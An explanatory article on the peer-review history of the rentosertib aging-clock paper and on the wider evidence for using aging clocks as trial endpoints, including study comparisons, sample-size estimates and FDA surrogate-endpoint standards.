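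A referee called the analysis circular. Clocks use proteins that change with age, and many of those also change with health. A drug that improves patients' health is therefore bound to change some of the proteins the clocks use.

The comparison also favors the clocks because their lists of proteins are longer, so they would include more of the altered proteins even if rentosertib changed proteins at random. The drug altered 326 of the 2,841 proteins measured, or about 11%. By chance, about six of those would appear on a list of 50 fibrosis markers, about 23 among ProtAge's 204 inputs, and roughly 250 among the 2,246 inputs of the earlier whole-body OrganAge. ipfP3GPT uses every protein on the panel, so its inputs include any protein the drug changes.

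Zhavoronkov had conceded in his first reply that counting proteins was not enough, because some fibrosis markers, such as PDGFB, are very important in aging clocks. After the referee's criticism, the authors removed the figure and the analysis. Zhavoronkov agreed that the argument was circular, and added that because Insilico had chosen TNIK partly for its links to aging, it was no surprise that a TNIK inhibitor changed proteins used by clocks trained on age.

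That reason applies to the clock results too, though less strongly. Insilico Medicine says it used aging clocks to identify TNIK as a target. If a company chooses a target because it predicts age, a drug aimed at that target may well lower predicted age, whether or not the target helps cause aging. The trial used different clocks, and TNIK is not on the protein panel, so the shift was far from guaranteed. But the company's successful prediction is weaker evidence than if TNIK had come from research that did not use clocks.

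A Nature referee pointed out that very few of the proteins highlighted in the rentosertib paper were among the blood proteins that an earlier study had found to predict how IPF will progress. This small overlap is at most weak evidence that the drug did more than treat IPF. More of the predictive proteins might be expected to change if the drug affected the blood only by treating IPF, but a study this small will miss many real changes, and proteins that predict who will get worse do not necessarily respond to treatment. Zhavoronkov did not use the small overlap as evidence for an effect on aging. He replied that it did not mean the changes had little to do with the disease.

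### How the claims changed in peer review

In his opening letter to Nature Biotechnology, Zhavoronkov wrote that the authors had received comments from Nature's referees before transferring the paper. He did not mention a rejection, although journals usually suggest a transfer after deciding not to publish a paper themselves.

The Nature referees had already questioned whether the shift showed slower aging or a treated lung disease. The team replied that it would call rentosertib a candidate geroprotector (a possible treatment for aging itself) that needed further validation. But in the same letter, Zhavoronkov described the work as the first demonstration that a drug designed around the hallmarks of aging "shows geroprotective effects in humans". The draft sent to the new referees still stated that conclusion in its title.

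One of those referees was much more positive than the others, and thought that the authors had answered most of the earlier criticism and that the work was important as a test of aging clocks in a real trial. The same referee rejected a demand from a colleague at Nature for evidence that clocks measure causes of aging. A useful biomarker does not have to cause anything, but it should be reproducible, technically sound and able to predict outcomes that matter to patients.

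Nature Biotechnology's editors also set aside the demand for causality. That is sensible for a tool that predicts risk, but a claim about treatment needs a higher standard. Grey hair is a reasonable guide to a person's age, but dyeing it does not slow aging. A fall in predicted age can count as a benefit only after someone shows that lowering it with a drug leads to better health.

The next revision made the method the subject of the paper and called the study a "blueprint". It also removed a diagram of TNIK's signalling pathways, and a diagram of the proposed research process later took its place. The title published by Nature Biotechnology does not name rentosertib. It presents the use of proteomic clocks in a phase 2a trial as support for "simultaneous geroprotective assessment", which is a claim about how to test drugs.

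The revised text also states that the small sample, short duration and reliance on computation "limit our ability to conclusively claim rentosertib's human geroprotector status". It still suggests, in a line quoted by Gizmodo, that "the drug may modulate complementary dimensions of biological aging".

Insilico's announcement went further, presenting the result as a reversal of biological age. The difference matters because a clock can give a younger age even if the patient has not become any younger. Some news reports repeated the stronger claim. In *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*, O'Sullivan (2026) describes "a 3 to 4-year reversal in biological age", with a heading about how the drug may help to reverse aging.

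Zhavoronkov was more careful in a Wall Street Journal interview (Negrin Ochoa, 2026, *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes That Its AI-Discovered Fibrosis Drug Can Reverse*). He called the largest reduction, six years, "very promising" but said it would take a decade to prove that the drug was anti-aging, if regulators approved it at all. He also said no drug had ever been clinically proven to extend life.

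### What other scientists said

Doctors outside the study mostly shared the referees' concern. In remarks to Medical News Today quoted in O'Sullivan's article, Dung Trinh, an internist in California, called the agreement between the clocks intriguing but said some of the changes might reflect improvement in the lung disease. Zeeshan Khan, who heads geriatric medicine at a New Jersey hospital, said what ultimately matters is whether patients live healthier and more functional lives, which blood proteins measured over a 12-week trial can't show.

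In the New York Times report reprinted by The Star, Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has written a book on healthy aging, called the drug "encouraging" but said there was not yet a definitive trial. Evelyne Bischof, a longevity specialist at Tel Aviv University, expects researchers to use the study's methods in future trials. Her comment is about the method and not the drug, so it fits the published paper well.

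Vadim Gladyshev is less independent because his laboratory built OrganAge. He was enthusiastic about the fall in predicted age but acknowledged that the study was small and that aging clocks are not always reliable.

Öz and The Star both point out that a test in people without IPF is missing. If predicted age fell in them too, healing of scarred lungs could not explain it, though a direct effect on blood proteins still could. It would be quicker to run the same six clocks on blood taken from IPF patients before and after they start nintedanib or pirfenidone. If those drugs also lowered predicted age by about three years, there would be little reason to think that rentosertib had a special effect on aging. If they helped the lungs but left predicted age unchanged, there would be a much stronger case that rentosertib affects aging separately from treating the lungs.

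## What other trials show about clocks as a measure of treatment

Rentosertib is one of many treatments that have lowered predicted age on some clock. *Turning back time*, a 2026 review of newer clocks based on DNA methylation, covers treatments including a plant-rich diet, endurance exercise, a statin, omega-3 supplements, umbilical cord plasma and ketamine infusions. These treatments may all slow aging, or predicted age may be fairly easy to lower. To find out, researchers need trials that also record who falls ill or dies, but few trials with clock readings have done so.

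### The comparison of 51 studies

The broadest comparison, *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026), came out a few weeks before the rentosertib paper. The team ran the same 16 clocks on 3,128 blood samples from 51 studies of treatments that might prolong healthy life. All 16 clocks use DNA methylation rather than proteins. The team adjusted the readings for age, put them on a common scale and compared each person's readings before and after treatment. A change of 0.2 on that scale is about one year on the best-known clocks.

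The average change in clock readings was −0.06, or roughly four months. Drugs lowered readings more, with an average change of −0.09, or about half a year. Across the 16 clocks, 19 treatments significantly lowered readings, five raised them and 26 did neither. These counts add up to 50, although the total was 51. After correction for multiple testing, 13 treatments still lowered readings and three raised them.

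Rentosertib's effect looks very large by comparison. ProtAge's age gaps have a standard deviation of about three years, so a three-year fall on that clock would be an effect of about one standard deviation, more than ten times the average for drugs. Protein clock readings may be easier to change because protein levels can change within days.

Even the modest methylation results may overstate the treatments' effects. To decide whether a treatment worked, the team counted its effects on 16 clocks as 16 separate results, although clocks run on the same blood share many of their errors. The main analysis also compared people with their own baselines rather than with a placebo group. The team did check four untreated control datasets and found no significant average change in them.

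#### Which clocks moved

Clocks trained to predict mortality or the pace of aging responded most consistently, especially versions redesigned to reduce measurement noise. DunedinPACE, which estimates how fast a person is aging, fell significantly in 16 studies and rose in only one. The older clocks, trained to predict chronological age, rose in some studies and fell in others, with no clear pattern.

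In the rentosertib group on 60 mg once daily, readings from the age-trained clocks fell and those from the mortality-trained clocks did not, the reverse of the methylation pattern. One possible reason is that age-trained methylation clocks rely heavily on random changes that build up in DNA. Sehgal and colleagues found that changes on Horvath's clock, the best known of these, had a correlation of 0.50 with a measure of this drift, compared with −0.06 for the methylation version of PhenoAge. A drug has no obvious way to undo random drift, but it can easily change a protein that the body constantly makes and clears. If that is the explanation, the team's advice to prefer mortality and pace-of-aging clocks may not hold for proteins.

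It may be hard to generalize even from one protein clock to another, because they can be built on different measurement platforms. *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews clocks from several platforms. Zhavoronkov told a referee that the rentosertib investigators had not collected the matching data that methylation clocks need, so the trial cannot help to link protein clocks to methylation clocks.

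#### Which treatments moved them

Sehgal and colleagues propose two checks on whether an effect is real. Clocks of the same generation should move together within a study, and the same clocks should move again in a second study of the same treatment.

Anti-TNF drugs, which block an inflammatory protein, passed both checks in patients with arthritis and inflammatory bowel disease. Two types of Mediterranean diet passed both in healthy people. Senolytics, which are meant to kill senescent cells, did badly across five studies. Clocks disagreed within studies, and one clock moved in opposite directions in different studies. The second check, whether results agree across studies, is much harder to pass by luck. It can't yet be applied to rentosertib because only one trial of the drug has produced clock readings.

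The success of anti-TNF drugs may not show slower aging, because the patients had the inflammatory diseases that these drugs treat. The same problem affects the whole collection of studies. On a noise-reduced version of PhenoAge, the average change was −0.32, or about 1.6 years, in the ten studies of people with a disease, but only about −0.04 in the 41 studies of healthy people. The team suggests that sick people have more room for improvement, but also warns that clocks trained on risk factors such as inflammation may be responding to those factors and not to aging itself. DunedinPACE was the exception, with similar responses in sick and healthy people.

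 DunedinPACE is the exception, with similar responses in sick and healthy people.

Aging clocks do not always register interventions linked to longer life. Quitting smoking lengthens life, yet it significantly lowered biological age on only one of the newer, noise-reduced clocks. Gastric bypass surgery lowered it on none of them, although severely obese people who have the operation tend to live longer. The studies may have been too small or too short to detect an effect, but a company that relied on these clocks might have abandoned a useful treatment.

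### How many patients a trial needs

Sehgal and colleagues do not calculate sample sizes, but their effect sizes allow a rough estimate. Suppose two readings from the same person have a correlation of 0.9. Changes then have a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or 0.45 on the common scale. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d against placebo, a trial needs:

people per group ≈ 15.7 × 0.45² ÷ d²

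| True effect | Approximate years | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (average for drugs) | 0.5 | 390 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 80 |
| 0.32 (noise-reduced PhenoAge in patients) | 1.6 | 30 |

These numbers double if the correlation is 0.8. They could rise further because the effects come from before-and-after comparisons, and some of each change might also have occurred on placebo.

Zhavoronkov defended the size of the rentosertib study by citing a review of 22 trials of rapamycin, another candidate aging drug. Those trials had a median of 38 participants and a median length of 82 days. Small, short trials are therefore normal in this field, but that doesn't mean they are big enough. By the formula above, a trial with 11 people per group could reliably detect only effects of about 2.7 years or more on the methylation clocks.

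### Trials in which predicted age fell

Zhavoronkov cited the TRIIM trial as a precedent for rentosertib's fading effect. In that trial, nine healthy men took growth hormone, the hormone DHEA and the diabetes drug metformin for a year to try to regrow the thymus, an immune organ that shrinks with age. The trial had no control group, so we can't tell how far the men's clock readings would have moved without treatment.

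In his reply to the referees, Zhavoronkov wrote that TRIIM "similarly observed epigenetic age acceleration after a prolonged intervention". This looks like a misreading, because the acceleration that the TRIIM investigators reported was a faster fall in predicted age toward the end of the year. One referee accepted the precedent, but another objected that TRIIM was a very different trial, done in healthy men, and that other scientists had criticized it.

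A trial of plasma exchange would have been a better precedent. In this procedure, a machine removes the liquid part of a person's blood and replaces it, here with a solution of the protein albumin. Investigators randomly assigned volunteers without known chronic disease to a sham procedure or to one of three treatment groups of ten people, each on a different schedule. One treated group also received antibodies from donors. The team ran 35 methylation clocks on blood taken before the first, fourth and sixth sessions.

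By the second sample, predicted age had fallen by an average of 2.6 years in the group that received antibodies and by 1.3 years in the group treated once a month. By the third sample, no group differed significantly from the sham group on the clocks overall, even though treatment had continued. These volunteers had no lung disease, so a fall that fades during treatment is not unique to people with IPF.

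The investigators suspected that the body was compensating, because people with the largest early falls also had the largest later rises. But both changes depend on the middle reading, so if it is too low by chance, the early fall and the later rise will both look too large. Noise alone would produce a correlation of −0.5 between the two changes. The sham group showed no such correlation, but in a group of about ten people, a correlation of that size would often not be statistically significant.

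The antibodies also changed the mix of white blood cells. Different cell types have different methylation patterns, so a new mix can lower a clock's reading without making any cell younger.

DO-HEALTH, a randomized trial of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise in older adults, is more useful because it recorded illness as well as clock readings. Among all 2,157 participants, the treatments had additive protective effects against invasive cancer and prefrailty, an early stage of frailty. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* reports that omega-3 also improved readings on methylation clocks, and that the benefits of the three treatments were additive, especially on PhenoAge. These results are encouraging, but they come from one trial, and a treatment can lower a clock's reading and prevent cancer through separate mechanisms.

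### Predicting death and predicting benefit

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. In *Comparing the Responsiveness of Epigenetic Aging Biomarkers*, Sehgal says that using validated markers in this way could cut the time needed to find out which treatments work from decades to a few years or even months.

Predicting who will die is not enough to make a clock a surrogate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people of the same age, half have high readings on a clock and half have low ones. Over five years, 100 of the 500 with high readings die, compared with 50 of the 500 with low readings. In this example, the clock predicts death because damaged arteries both kill people and release a protein that raises the reading.

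Now suppose a drug blocks the release of that protein but doesn't change the arteries. Investigators give the drug to 500 people with high readings and a placebo to another 500. In the drug group, 400 people drop to a low reading. Based on the clock, deaths in that group should fall from 100 to 60 (10% of 400 plus 20% of 100). But because the drug didn't change the arteries, 100 people die in each group.

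Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed them. In a large placebo-controlled trial run later, more patients died on two of those drugs than on placebo.

To show that a clock is a good surrogate, researchers need randomized trials of several treatments that measure both predicted age and health outcomes. Treatments that lower predicted age more should also prevent more illness or death. Blood pressure largely meets this standard for stroke, across drugs that work in quite different ways. Sehgal and colleagues write that nobody has yet established how large a change in the methylation clocks must be to matter to patients.

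Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* argues that a clock can be trusted for a treatment only after slow, expensive lifespan studies of that treatment, which would defeat the purpose of the clock. This is a fair description of the position today, but it seems too pessimistic in the long run, because a clock that had proved accurate for many different treatments would deserve some trust with a new one.

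### What a regulator would need

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health share a set of definitions called BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools). Three of its terms cover most of the disagreement about aging clocks:

| Term | What it requires | Evidence for the clocks in the rentosertib study |
|---|---|---|
| Risk biomarker | The reading predicts future illness in people who don't yet have it | Good for ProtAge, PAC and OrganAge in UK Biobank |
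| Response biomarker | The reading changes when people receive a treatment | The permutation test supports this for rentosertib |
| Surrogate endpoint | The effect on the reading predicts the effect on how patients feel, function or survive | None so far |

Moqri, Herzog and colleagues, a consortium that includes Zhavoronkov and Gladyshev, have proposed definitions and a classification for aging biomarkers in particular.

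The FDA can formally qualify a biomarker, which lets any company use it for a stated purpose without having to justify it again. The applicant first sends a letter of intent describing the biomarker and its proposed use, then a plan for filling the gaps in the evidence, and finally the full evidence. The FDA must accept each submission before the applicant can send the next.

The evidence a clock needs depends on its stated purpose. Evidence that ProtAge predicts illness would be needed to use it to choose high-risk volunteers for a trial, but replacing a count of new diseases with a 12-month change in ProtAge would require outcome trials that nobody has run. A company can also ask the FDA to accept a surrogate for a single drug. The agency sometimes grants accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, usually with further trials to confirm the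 benefit.

The Nature Biotechnology referee who did not insist on a causal marker still wanted one that is reproducible and predicts outcomes in different settings. That is demanding, because a marker that isn't causal can be a good guide for one treatment and a bad one for another. Fever, for example, does not cause an infection. When an antibiotic lowers a fever, the patient is usually recovering, but paracetamol lowers it without treating the infection. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* sets a stricter standard, under which the marker must mediate the link between the treatment and the outcome.

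Zhavoronkov and his coauthors on the rentosertib paper propose to work toward aging trials in stages. In the "blueprint" he describes, researchers start with a drug that has a plausible link to aging and add clocks to an ordinary trial in patients with a disease. They use the readings to form hypotheses and pick out promising drugs, which they then test in dedicated studies of aging. Zhavoronkov accepts that such studies of rentosertib would have to include people without IPF. He also recommends combining several kinds of clock in future trials. The revised paper discusses obstacles such as patient consent and regulation.

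This plan is a cheap way to find candidates, because the disease trial would take place anyway. But ages predicted by methylation clocks tend to fall furthest in people who are ill, so if protein clocks behave similarly, the first stage will let through many drugs that only treat the disease. The plan also needs long follow-up at some stage, or it will produce more falls in predicted age without showing whether they matter for health.

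*Does Modulation of an Epigenetic Clock Define a Geroprotector?* (Schork, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2022) discusses whether clocks should be primary endpoints, which decide whether a trial has succeeded, or only secondary ones. According to *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, the planned TAME trial of metformin would instead measure how long people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes go before developing one of several age-related diseases. The trial has not started, but if it goes ahead and the investigators store blood samples along the way, they could also test whether metformin's effect on a clock matches its effect on disease.
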